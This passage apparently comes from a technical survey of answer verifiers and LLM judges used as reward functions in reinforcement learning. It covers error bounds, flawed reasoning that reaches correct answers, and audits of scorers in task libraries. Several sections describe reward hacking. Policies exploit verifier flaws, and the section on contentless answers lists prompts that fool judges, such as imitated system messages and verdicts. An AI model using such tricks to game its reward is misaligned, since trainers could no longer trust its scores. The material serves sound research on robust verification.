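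A single wrong answer that passes proves a verifier unsound under the stated contract, even if the test is tiny and artificial, but the rates measured in such tests don't generalise. Ray's problems are simple, the wrong answers come from fixed templates, and the narrow confidence intervals (82.4% to 84.1% for the faulty mathematics verifier) reflect only which cases each run drew from the same pool. Huang and colleagues measured precision above 99% on one model's ordinary responses. The two results are compatible because the templates concentrate on mistakes that ordinary responses seldom contain.

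### What a clean result proves

If a verifier rejects every constructed wrong answer, we know only that it didn't fail on those answers. To conclude anything about other wrong answers, we need an assumption about how the tested ones were chosen.

Suppose the tester draws n wrong answers independently at random from some population, and the verifier accepts a share p of that population. The probability that it accepts none of the n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

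(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate after n random cases without a false positive.

| Wrong answers tried, none accepted | Upper bound from 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

So even if Ray's 60 wrong answers had been a random sample, the narrower verifier could still accept almost 5% of wrong answers. Building cases from templates weakens this bound. Math-Verify accepted all ten partial answers and none of the other wrong responses, which suggests that cases of one kind tend to pass or fail together. If the 60 cases consist of six kinds with ten near-copies each, they may provide only as much evidence as about six independent cases, for which the exact bound is 39%.

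The bound also applies only to the population the tester sampled. A random sample from a template generator gives a bound for that generator, so a bound for a particular policy requires sampling and labeling that policy's wrong responses.

Even that bound stops applying once the policy trains against the verifier. A verifier might accept one wrong answer in 10,000, always because the answer contains the same odd phrase. A test on 1,000 random wrong answers has a 90% chance of missing this flaw. A training run that scores 1,000 wrong responses per step has an 86% chance of producing the phrase at least once within 20 steps. If the other responses in its group are rejected, GRPO gives the accepted one a large positive advantage, which makes the phrase more likely next time. The share of wrong answers that pass can then rise far above one in 10,000, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

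Ray shows this effect on a small scale with a search program. At first, 51% of the mathematics cases, 89% of the tool calls and 53% of the programs passed the faulty verifier but failed the strict one. The search kept those cases and mutated them further, and after one round the figure was 100% for all three. The faulty verifiers had large flaws to begin with, so we can't infer from this result how quickly a policy would find a rare one. Gupta and Joshi suspect that tests on fixed sets of outputs understate how often a policy produces exploitable false positives, but note that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

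### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A response to the coin problem could argue that exactly one head either comes up or doesn't, so the probability is 1/2. The value is right, but the argument is nonsense. A verifier that compares final answers will accept the response, and better extraction, parsing or comparison won't help. If the contract covers the reasoning, accepting it is a false positive.

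In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected flawed responses from a small Qwen3 model trained only on the correctness of its final answers. They sorted the flaws into six types.

| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected conditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
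| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then concluding that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Confused working that suddenly arrives at the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

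These flaws differ greatly in severity. A student might lose one mark for forgetting to check that x is not 0, but cancelling the 6s in 16/64 deserves no marks. The absolute-value example also shows how an answer built to be wrong can accidentally be correct, because the error changes a sign but not the requested value.

To find where the miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and searched for its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They suspect that the model had memorised some answers during its original training. The difference supports this, but the table has only 21 miracle steps, so chance could explain part of it.

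Two mistakes can also cancel and produce a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) describes an AIME problem about rhombi centered at the origin with corners on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than BD², the square of one diagonal, for every such rhombus. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square with diagonal a and put a corner at (a/2, a/2), which gives a² = 480, the correct answer. But each coordinate of that corner should be a/(2√2), which gives a² = 960. The coordinate error halved the result, which cancelled the doubling caused by assuming a square.

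#### How common it is

Estimates vary with the problems, the models and the definition of bad reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students grade solutions by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems. The grading standard was strict and required every step to follow from the problem and the earlier steps. The models got 117 answers right, but only 58 of those solutions had sound reasoning. On International Mathematical Olympiad problems, 13 answers were right and none had sound reasoning.

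*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) mainly counts how many of the standard steps a solution covers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) look for solutions that replace the step a problem is meant to test with a shortcut such as guessing, enumeration or numerical search. They study eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

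| Source | What counts as bad reasoning | Share of right answers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Any step that doesn't follow | 59 of 117 (50%) |
| Mang and colleagues | Any of the six flaws, on 32 questions chosen because a weaker model got them right only by flawed reasoning | From 4 of 29 (14%) for GPT-5 to 12 of 25 (48%) for o4-mini |
| *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* | A process score of 3 or less | 66 of 996 (7%) |
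| Ren and colleagues | A shortcut in place of the essential step | Lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (8.2%), highest for GPT-4.1 (44.1%) |

Ren and colleagues used a panel of language models to detect the shortcuts and describe their figures as lower bounds. Compared with expert labels, the panel missed 40 of 103 shortcut solutions and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean ones. At these error rates, if the true share of shortcut solutions is t, the panel would flag about 0.61t + 0.17(1 − t) of all solutions. This underestimates t only if t is more than about 30%. The reported share among right answers is below 30% for every model except GPT-4.1, so those figures could be too high.

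The error rates may not hold for other solutions, because Ren and colleagues deliberately included many suspicious ones in the expert-labelled set. On easy problems, the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions, far fewer than a false-alarm rate of 17% would produce. The error rates are therefore rough estimates that could be too high or too low.

Ren and colleagues' definition of a shortcut also covers some valid reasoning. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, found that the primes must lie near 200,162, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. A matching product proves the answer, because every whole number has only one factorisation into primes. They still count the solution as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. A verifier should accept this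 solution if its contract requires valid reasoning, and could reject it only if the contract prescribes the method.

Annotation rules can make a similar difference. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* marks the earliest false statement in a solution as an error even if the model later corrects it. A solution that reaches the right answer after correcting a mistake therefore counts as a right answer with an error in the reasoning.

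#### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

A common measure of mathematical ability is Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K responses to a problem has the right answer. Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to be correct. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) If a model writes G responses, C of which have the right answer and D of which have both the right answer and correct reasoning, then

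Pass@K = 1 − (G−C choose K) / (G choose K),

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G−D choose K) / (G choose K).

If four of eight responses have the right answer but only one of those four is a sound solution, Pass@2 is 1 − 6/28, or 79%, while CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 21/28, or 25%.

Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K to settle a dispute about RLVR. Models trained with RLVR usually beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models often catch up or overtake them when both get many attempts. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the correct answers base models reach over many attempts come from bad reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RLVR-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, on AIME 2024 and 2025. Under CoT-Pass@K, the RLVR-trained model stayed clearly ahead for every K up to 1,024.

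The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, perhaps because the problems were easy or the untrained model had seen them before. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

The result also depends on the judge, a language model with 8 billion parameters that checked each chain of thought three times. Wen and colleagues report scores with one, two or three approvals required, and they checked some difficult cases by hand. Repeated checks reduce random mistakes, but the same model may make the same mistake every time. These mistakes matter more when K is large. When K equals the number of responses, one sound solution counts the problem as solved, so a single wrong approval among 1,024 responses can change the problem's score from 0 to 1. Wrong approvals would mostly help the untrained model and narrow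 the gap, while wrong rejections could widen it if the judge more often rejects sound solutions written in the untrained model's style.

Wen and colleagues also argue that rewarding correct final answers favours sound reasoning on average. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer and β the probability that unsound reasoning does. If α is greater than β, sound responses have an above-average expected reward, so GRPO gives them a positive advantage on average and unsound ones a negative advantage. With α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and equal numbers of sound and unsound responses, the average advantages are about +0.6 and −0.6.

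But an unsound response that happens to reach the right answer still gets an advantage of about +0.8, the same as a sound one. After 180 steps of Wen and colleagues' training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of those correct responses.

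## Language models as verifiers

Several error rates in the previous sections depend on a language model to label answers as correct or incorrect. Developers can also use a language model, often called a judge, as the verifier itself, so that its output becomes the score or reward. Judges can recognise many correct answers that rule-based verifiers reject, but some also accept responses that contain no answer.

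### What a judge receives and returns

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge as a function of the question, the reference answer and the response. Some judges return a score, which a threshold converts into a verdict of accept or reject. Developers often omit or shorten some of the inputs, which changes the judge's task.

| Input | The judge's task | Main limitation |
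|---|---|---|
| Reference and extracted answer | Compare two expressions | It doesn't know which units, rounding or form the question requires |
| Question, reference and extracted answer | Compare two expressions in context | It can't notice that the extractor took the wrong text |
| Question, reference and whole response | Find the final answer and compare it | A long response has more room for misleading text |
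| Question and response, without a reference | Check the solution or solve the problem | It may be unable to solve the problem |

Huang and colleagues used the first two kinds. They gave general-purpose models the shorter prompt, to keep them from overthinking the comparison, and gave models fine-tuned for verification the longer one. Both prompts specify a boxed 1 if the answers are equivalent and a boxed 0 if not. The shorter prompt also specifies 0 for nonsense such as a random string. Cai and colleagues describe a judge of the last kind, which receives the problem and the model's solution but no reference answer.

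A program has to extract the verdict from the text that a generative judge writes. A discriminative judge, such as the xVerify models that Huang and colleagues tested, doesn't need this step.

The extra text can help with difficult comparisons. In the trigonometry problem mentioned earlier, the reference answer is π/4 and a rule-based verifier rejected 45°. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a general model, worked out that 45 × π/180 = π/4 and accepted the answer. Nobody had to write a rule for degrees, because the model had already learned the conversion. A language model can also judge answers in words without a special rule, such as "odd" for "any odd number of participants", which a symbolic parser can't handle.

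Generative judges that sample their output can also be inconsistent, accepting an answer on one run and rejecting it on the next. Huang and colleagues ran the judges based on DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling to reduce repetition in the output. If two responses in a GRPO group give identical answers, such a judge could give one a reward of 1 and the other 0.

### Accuracy on ordinary responses

Huang and colleagues tested the judges on the same mathematics responses as the rule-based verifiers. The precision and recall in the table are averages of their results for the four datasets. The last column covers only the responses that Math-Verify had not accepted.

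| Verifier | Type | Precision | Recall | Recall where Math-Verify did not accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Rule-based | 99.5% | 92.9% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | General, generative | 97.5% | 76.1% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General, generative | 99.2% | 92.6% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | General, generative | 98.4% | 92.1% | 59% |
| xVerify-3B | Specialised, discriminative | 99.3% | 95.2% | 78% |
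| general-verifier (1.5B) | Specialised, generative | 99.1% | 97.2% | 86% |

The two general 7B judges recover more than half of the correct answers that Math-Verify misses, but their overall recall is no higher than Math-Verify's, so they must also reject some correct answers that it accepts. Qwen2.5-7B rejects about 4% of the correct answers that Math-Verify accepts, and the small DeepSeek model rejects more than a fifth. Huang and colleagues attribute these mistakes to overthinking simple cases. Rules and judges therefore make partly complementary errors, which is the reason for the hybrid verifiers discussed in a later section.

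Specialised judges do better. The general-verifier model has only 1.5 billion parameters but recovers 86% of the correct answers that Math-Verify misses.

The judge's precision is lower on the responses that Math-Verify did not accept. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B it falls to 79%, but only about 17% of these responses were correct. Out of 1,000 of them, the judge would accept about 100 of the 170 correct ones and 27 of the 830 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of about 3%.

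### A judge that accepted 168 wrong answers

Cai and colleagues got a much worse result from a judge. They compared it with a rule-based checker on responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, to the 500 problems of MATH-500.

| Verifier | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 (10.4% of all items) | 0 |
| Language model judge | 81 (16.2% of all items) | 168 (33.6% of all items) |

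The percentages are shares of all 500 items, so they are not the false-negative and false-positive rates defined at the start. Calculating those rates requires the number of correct responses, which Cai and colleagues don't report alongside these counts.

The counts still give lower bounds on both error rates. The judge accepted 168 wrong responses, so at most 332 responses were correct, and its false-negative rate was at least 81/332, or 24%. It rejected 81 correct responses, so at most 419 were wrong, and its false-positive rate was at least 168/419, or 40%.

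The two rates can't both be that low. If c responses were correct, Youden's index for the judge is

1 − 81/c − 168/(500 − c).

The index is largest when c is about 205, and even then it is less than 0.04, so this judge's verdicts carried almost no information about which responses were correct. The same c would give the rule-based checker an index of 0.75.

It is unclear why the judge did so badly. The paper's lightweight judge is TinyV, the 1.5B verifier introduced by Xu and colleagues, but the paper attributes the counts only to an "LLM verifier". Elsewhere, Cai and colleagues report that, among responses the rules had rejected during training, TinyV accepted 93% of the correct ones and 3% of the wrong ones, an index of 0.90. The two results can hardly come from the same judge with the same kind of input. If the judge in the MATH-500 test had no reference answer, that could explain much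 of the difference.

Some labels may also be wrong. In the two records that Cai and colleagues print, the label matches Math-Verify's result. If Math-Verify supplied all the labels, a correct answer it marked wrong would count as a false positive when the judge accepted it. This probably explains only a small part of the 168 false positives, because Math-Verify had 95% recall on MATH in Huang and colleagues' test, and at that rate it would have missed fewer than 20 correct answers here.

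The printed false positive is certainly the judge's mistake. The problem asks for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. The response copies down a different sum and then repeats an empty box until it ends, but the judge gave it the full score of 1.

The printed false negative concerns seven islands, each of which has a 1/5 chance of containing treasure. The probability that exactly four of them do is

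35 × (1/5)⁴ × (4/5)³ = 448/15625 = 0.028672.

The response boxed the exact decimal equivalent of the reference fraction. The rule-based checker rejected it because the reference was a fraction, even though Cai and colleagues describe the checker as testing numerical equivalence. Math-Verify accepted the decimal, but the judge rejected it, although recognising such equivalences is supposed to be the advantage of using a model.

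### Responses with no answer in them

The repeated empty box is a simple example of a response that passes despite containing no mathematics. Huang and colleagues tested for this weakness systematically. They wrote 13 kinds of contentless or misleading answer and gave each judge one of each kind for each of 471 problems, or 6,123 answers in total.

Some of these answers are single symbols or strings of random characters. Others contain a claim that the answer is correct, with or without an explanation, but not the answer itself. A third group imitates text with authority over the judge, such as a system message or the judge's own verdict. The remaining kinds are mostly similar claims disguised with HTML, LaTeX, unusual characters or another language. All of them should fail because none contains a solution.

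The table shows how often four of the judges accepted six of these kinds, followed by figures for all 13.

| Content of the answer | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-72B | general-verifier | xVerify-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single symbol or nothing | 44.4% | 0.4% | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| Random characters | 5.5% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| A claim to be correct, with an explanation | 77.9% | 0.0% | 28.5% | 1.1% |
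| A claim to be correct, made with authority | 20.8% | 1.3% | 22.1% | 0.2% |
| An imitation of the judge's verdict | 22.7% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| An imitation of a system message | 41.6% | 10.0% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Average of all 13 kinds | 23.7% | 1.2% | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| Highest of all 13 kinds | 77.9% | 10.0% | 28.5% | 1.1% |

When a judge supplies the rewards, its highest false-positive rate for any one kind of answer matters more than its average, because a policy can earn reward with just one kind of wrong answer that passes. Qwen2.5-72B accepts one in ten imitations of a system message, although its average makes it look almost perfectly robust.

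A judge can be highly accurate on ordinary responses and still make these errors. General-verifier has the highest recall of the judges in the accuracy table and 99% precision, yet it accepts more than a quarter of the unsupported explanations. Ordinary responses almost never consist of a bare claim to be correct, so testing on them can't reveal the problem.

Fine-tuning a model to verify answers can make it accept more misleading ones. Huang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 20,000 examples of verification. Its recall on the responses that Math-Verify did not accept rose from 49% to 62%, but it also accepted more of the misleading answers, 18.8% on average, up from 12.3%.

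Larger models are usually more robust, though not for every kind of answer. The average rate for the general Qwen2.5 models falls from 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.2% at 72 billion. But the 32B model accepts 16.6% of the explanations, while the 14B and 72B models accept none. The Qwen models specialised in mathematics do much worse on this test. At 72 billion parameters, the mathematical model averages 12.0%, ten times the rate of the general one.

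#### Why discriminative judges resist

The two xVerify models are the only discriminative judges in the test, and neither accepted more than 1.1% of any kind of answer. Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Unlike a generative judge, a discriminative judge doesn't write text that a misleading answer could steer. Its training also focuses on separating correct answers from wrong ones, which may teach it to ignore irrelevant features of the wording.

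Two examples from the judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned support the first explanation. In both, a policy in training produced the misleading answer. In the first, the reference was 0.3 and the extracted answer was a single opening brace. The judge filled in the missing value from the reference, treated the brace as the set {0.3}, and accepted it on the grounds that a set with one element is equivalent to that element. In the second, the answer was a long string of random characters. The judge copied the string into its reasoning, then judged the two answers equivalent without comparing them.

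But Qwen2.5-72B is also generative and accepts far fewer of these answers than the smaller generative judges, so writing text first doesn't by itself make a judge easy to mislead. The xVerify models also differ from the others in their training data. Separating the effects would require training the same model twice on the same examples, once to write a comparison and once to output only the verdict.

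These judges are all based on models from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may have quite different rates. The misleading answers were also fixed in advance. Some imitate a verdict in words, for instance, while the prompts Huang and colleagues print ask for a boxed number. A policy that adapts to its judge could find wording that works better, and a later section describes training runs where this happened.

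*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges with misleading opening phrases. Cai and colleagues report that the judges had false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8% on answers that began by announcing a step-by-step solution. They attribute this range to specialised verifiers but give GPT-4o, a general model, as an example, so the range may combine results from specialised and general models.

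### Wrong answers from ordinary attempts

A judge that rejects empty answer boxes may still accept a plausible wrong answer. Yan and colleagues built two test sets from models' attempts at real problems, so the wrong answers are mistakes that models actually made.

The first set, also called VerifyBench, draws on questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning from 41 sources, sorted into four types by the form of the answer: numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options and free text. Twenty-two models each answered 8,000 questions sampled from this collection. A language model made a first guess at which responses were correct, then at least two people labelled each remaining response, with a third settling disagreements. The final set has 250 questions of each type, each with one correct and one wrong response, for a total of 2,000 responses.

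To build the second set, VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues generated about 1.45 million responses with 18 open models and had five strong language models judge them. They kept only responses on which the judges split three to two, sampled 2,000 of these for human labelling and ended up with 1,000. Of those, 709 were wrong. Yan and colleagues attribute this imbalance to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers.

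The table gives accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the human label. The first row is the accuracy a verifier would get by rejecting every answer.

| Verifier | Type | VerifyBench, numbers | VerifyBench, expressions | VerifyBench, all | VerifyBench-Hard, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | – | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Math-Verify | Rule-based | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% | 76.0% |
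| GPT-4o | General | 94.8% | 90.2% | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | General | 97.6% | 94.0% | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 98.0% | 94.8% | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify-3B | Specialised | 89.8% | 86.4% | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | Specialised | 92.0% | 84.8% | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Specialised | 94.2% | 89.8% | 92.6% | 87.9% |

#### The balanced set

Because half the responses in VerifyBench are correct, Youden's index is twice the accuracy, minus 1. For expressions, where equivalent forms matter most, the index is 0.51 for Math-Verify, 0.80 for CompassVerifier-32B and 0.90 for gpt-oss-120b. The judges are therefore clearly better than Math-Verify on expressions, although every judge in the table is less accurate on them than on numbers.

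If Math-Verify accepted no wrong expressions, an index of 0.51 would mean it rejected 49% of the correct ones. Huang and colleagues found that it rejected only about 7% of correct responses on their mathematics datasets. The two studies used different problems and models, and Yan and colleagues also included logic and general reasoning, so neither rate applies everywhere.

Math-Verify's overall score of 67% is an unfair measure of rule-based verification because it includes free-text answers, while the tool is designed for mathematical expressions. On free text it scores 51.6%, barely more than a verifier that rejects everything.

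#### The hard set

Large general models do better on the balanced set, VerifyBench, while specialised models appear to do better on the hard set, VerifyBench-Hard. GPT-4o beats CompassVerifier-3B by 3 points on VerifyBench but trails it by 12 on VerifyBench-Hard. About 8 of those 12 points come from multiple-choice questions, which make up 43% of the hard set.

Scores on the hard set are difficult to interpret because a verifier that rejects every answer would score 70.9%. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B score only slightly higher, and Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model, scores slightly lower at 70.6%. Math-Verify beats all three, perhaps because it rejects so many responses. Reporting the false-positive and false-negative rates separately would show whether a verifier distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones or rejects most answers.

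The selection method also lowers the scores of the five models used to choose the set, which include Qwen3-32B. These models split three to two on every response, so at most three could have been right each time. If they had given the same verdicts in the test, their average accuracy couldn't have exceeded 60%. Their published scores average 60.6%, so some verdicts must have changed. General models outside the five may make similar mistakes, which would lower their scores too. The specialised models' lead over general ones could therefore be smaller on difficult responses chosen in another way. CompassVerifier-32B tied with gpt-oss-120b, a general model outside the five, which suggests that specialisation isn't necessary for a high score.

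Li, Li and colleagues (2025) published another benchmark with the same name, *VerifyBench: A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Reasoning Verifiers Across Domains*, which Cai and colleagues cite as a test of verifier reliability. Anyone reporting a "VerifyBench" score therefore has to specify which benchmark they used.

### When a model argues for a wrong answer

The wrong responses in VerifyBench came from models that were asked to solve the problem. A verifier faces a harder test when a model is told to defend a wrong answer and can respond to the verifier's questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ran two such stress tests in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. One language model, the prover, argued for a wrong answer, and a second, the verifier, challenged the argument before deciding whether to accept the answer. The verifier rejected most, but not all, of the wrong answers.

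They also report simulations in which the prover was not instructed to mislead, using questions from Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. If the verifier's questioning works, the answers it accepts without revision should be more accurate than the rest. This was true for some pairs of models and tasks but not for others.

The verifier's task here is harder than comparing an answer with a reference. If a judge is given C as the correct option, it can reject an argument for B without reading it. These results are therefore most relevant to judges without a reference answer, like the one Cai and colleagues describe.

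Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were less accurate in this setting than when two models argued for opposing answers. In the experiments with human participants, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

A high rejection rate in a stress test doesn't limit how often a better argument would succeed. In the main part of their paper, Zhang and colleagues therefore describe a series of checks, each with a known maximum probability of passing a false claim, whatever the prover writes.

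One of their examples is Freivalds' test of a matrix product. To check the claim that AB = C, the verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If the claim is false, the two results agree with probability at most 1/2. A false claim therefore passes five independent tests with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%.

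Adding tests improves soundness, but it reduces completeness if the verifier makes mistakes, because each test is another chance to reject a correct claim. A verifier that carries out each test correctly 99% of the time will accept a correct product at least 95% of the time after five tests. If it carries out each test correctly only 90% of the time, that minimum falls to 59%.

Zhang and colleagues would allow a language model judge in their protocol only if its probability of passing a false claim were bounded for every possible strategy of the prover. Language model judges don't come with such a bound, and asking the same judge five times doesn't provide one, because a misleading argument that works once may work every time.

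## Checkers written for a particular task

A task-specific checker tests the answer with a short program, so a persuasive argument in the response has no effect on the verdict.

A procedural environment combines such a checker with a generator, a program that writes new problems on demand. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents 400 environments and defines each as E = (I, P, R), where I is a text template, P a problem generator and R a verifier. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators with their own scorers, for subjects from algebra to board games, and *SynLogic* (2025) covers 35 logic tasks. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list Reasoning Gym among the libraries integrated into the company's collection of training environments, so an error in one of Reasoning Gym's scorers can reach people who have never looked at its code.

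### From problem to reward

One of Zeng and colleagues' environments asks for a path that visits every vertex of a directed graph exactly once. It works in four steps:

1. The generator puts the vertices in a random order and adds an edge from each vertex to the next, so at least one such path exists.
2. It adds more edges at random, which hide the path.
3. It inserts the list of edges into the template to produce the prompt.
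4. The verifier reads the path in the response, checks that every vertex appears once, and counts the steps that follow an existing edge.

Finding such a path in a large graph can take an impractical amount of computation, but the environment only has to check the path it receives.

The reward is (x/(N − 1))⁵, where N is the number of vertices and x is the number of valid steps. It equals 1 only for a valid path. In a graph with 11 vertices, a path with one impossible step gets 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A counting environment in the same collection gives more partial credit. Its reward is (min(c, y)/max(c, y))¹⁰, where c is the correct count and y is the response's count, so 999 gets 0.99 when the answer is 1,000. As with a relative tolerance, an off-by-one error in a large number barely lowers the reward.

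### A puzzle with two solutions

In a 4 × 4 Sudoku, each row, each column and each 2 × 2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. This one has four empty cells and exactly two solutions.

| Row | Puzzle | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | _ _ 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 | 2 1 3 4 |
| 2 | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 |
| 3 | _ _ 4 3 | 2 1 4 3 | 1 2 4 3 |
| 4 | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 |

If the environment stores solution A and compares responses with it cell by cell, it rejects solution B, which is also correct. A policy has no information about which solution is stored, so if it chooses between the two at random, half of its correct answers fail. With k equally likely solutions, the false-negative rate is (k − 1)/k.

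Zeng and colleagues' generator makes Sudoku puzzles by hiding random cells in a complete grid, so a puzzle can easily have more than one solution. Their verifier therefore checks the response against the Sudoku rules rather than the original grid. A checker of this kind must also confirm that the response keeps the numbers given in the puzzle. Otherwise a policy could memorise one valid grid and submit it for every puzzle of that size.

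The same issue arises in *Reasoning Gym*, whose package description says that some tasks have one correct answer while others, such as Rubik's Cube and the number game Countdown, have many. Stojanovski and colleagues designed tasks with large solution spaces, partly to reduce reward hacking. But the more valid answers a task has, the more a scorer wrongly rejects if it accepts only one.

### An audit of Reasoning Gym and SynLogic

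Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) present their own collection of 50 generators in *REASONING CORE* and audit two older collections, Reasoning Gym and SynLogic. They confirmed material defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine SynLogic generators, counting only defects that occur with the default settings.

Language models did much of the searching. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 reviewed the source code, prompts, stored answers and scorers. In a separate pass, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted sample problems at the two lowest difficulty levels. A stronger Claude model and then a person reviewed every answer that earned less than full reward. Because the problems were easy, a lost reward was more likely to come from an error in the task. This pass can reveal wrong stored answers and correct answers that fail, but it can't reveal a scorer that accepts everything, because no answer would lose reward.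 Sileo and colleagues reproduced the confirmed failures by hand.

Four of the 13 Reasoning Gym defects concern scoring or verification. The other nine are wrong or unsupported stored answers, or prompts that don't match the calculation used to produce the answer.

#### A scorer that accepts any text

Reasoning Gym's `game_of_life_halting` task has a true-or-false answer. The scorer converts both the response and the reference answer to Python Booleans before comparing them. Python treats every non-empty string as true, including the string "False", so any non-empty response gets full credit, even the wrong label.

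Any model would get a near-perfect score on a benchmark with this scorer. In GRPO, if every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

#### An integral that remains unsolved

Reasoning Gym's `intermediate_integration` checks an antiderivative by differentiating it. But one branch of its generator creates `sin` and `cos` as undefined functions instead of SymPy's built-in sine and cosine, so SymPy may leave the integral unsolved. The stored answer is then the unevaluated integral from the question, which the scorer accepts because differentiating it gives back the original function.

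A response that copies the question might pass for the same reason, if the parser can read an unevaluated integral. Any checker that differentiates the response needs a rule against such answers.

#### Stored solutions that break the rules

SynLogic's `futoshiki` generator makes number grids with inequality signs between some of the cells. It fills the grid first and then chooses each sign at random, regardless of the numbers on either side, so each sign is wrong half the time. With the default four signs, the stored grid satisfies all of them with probability (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. If a scorer compares responses with the stored grid, a response to almost 94% of the puzzles can pass only by violating at least one displayed sign.

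The default version of `star_placement_puzzle`, also from SynLogic, always has the same stored answer. With rows and columns numbered from 0, the stars are at (0,0), (1,3), (2,1) and (3,2). The last two touch diagonally, which the rules forbid. The generator includes a function that would catch this, but the default branch doesn't call it before returning the answer.

The task in Reasoning Gym's `simple_geometry` is to find a missing angle of a convex polygon, but the generator checks only that this angle is positive. It would accept a quadrilateral with known angles of 40°, 50° and 60°, which makes the fourth 210°, even though no convex polygon has an angle above 180°.

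#### Correct answers that don't match the stored one

Sileo and colleagues list six more Reasoning Gym tasks separately, including `survo` and `codeio`. The `survo` scorer compares the submitted number grid cell by cell with a stored solution, although other grids can also solve the puzzle. For `codeio`, a response can propose an input to a program, but the scorer never runs the program on that input. If a program squares its input and the required output is 9, both 3 and −3 are correct, but a scorer whose reference answer is 3 rejects −3.

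The 13 exclude these six tasks because a more general verifier could accept the alternative answers. That is reasonable for classifying faults in the generator, but someone training with the supplied scorers still gets the false negatives. For them, 19 tasks are affected, or 18% of the library.

#### How to read the count

The audit found defects in 13 of 105 tasks, but it didn't measure how often each defect produces a wrong reward, so the share of wrong rewards could differ from 12%. The `game_of_life_halting` scorer fails on every non-empty wrong answer, while a defect in `calendar_arithmetic` matters only when an interval extends into the following year.

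Sileo and colleagues point out that the comparison with Reasoning Core is also unequal. They corrected their own tasks repeatedly during development, after finding faults such as differences between ordinary mathematical notation and Python's arithmetic. They audited the other collections afterwards, in reviews that were neither independent nor blinded, and they don't treat the result as a quality ranking.

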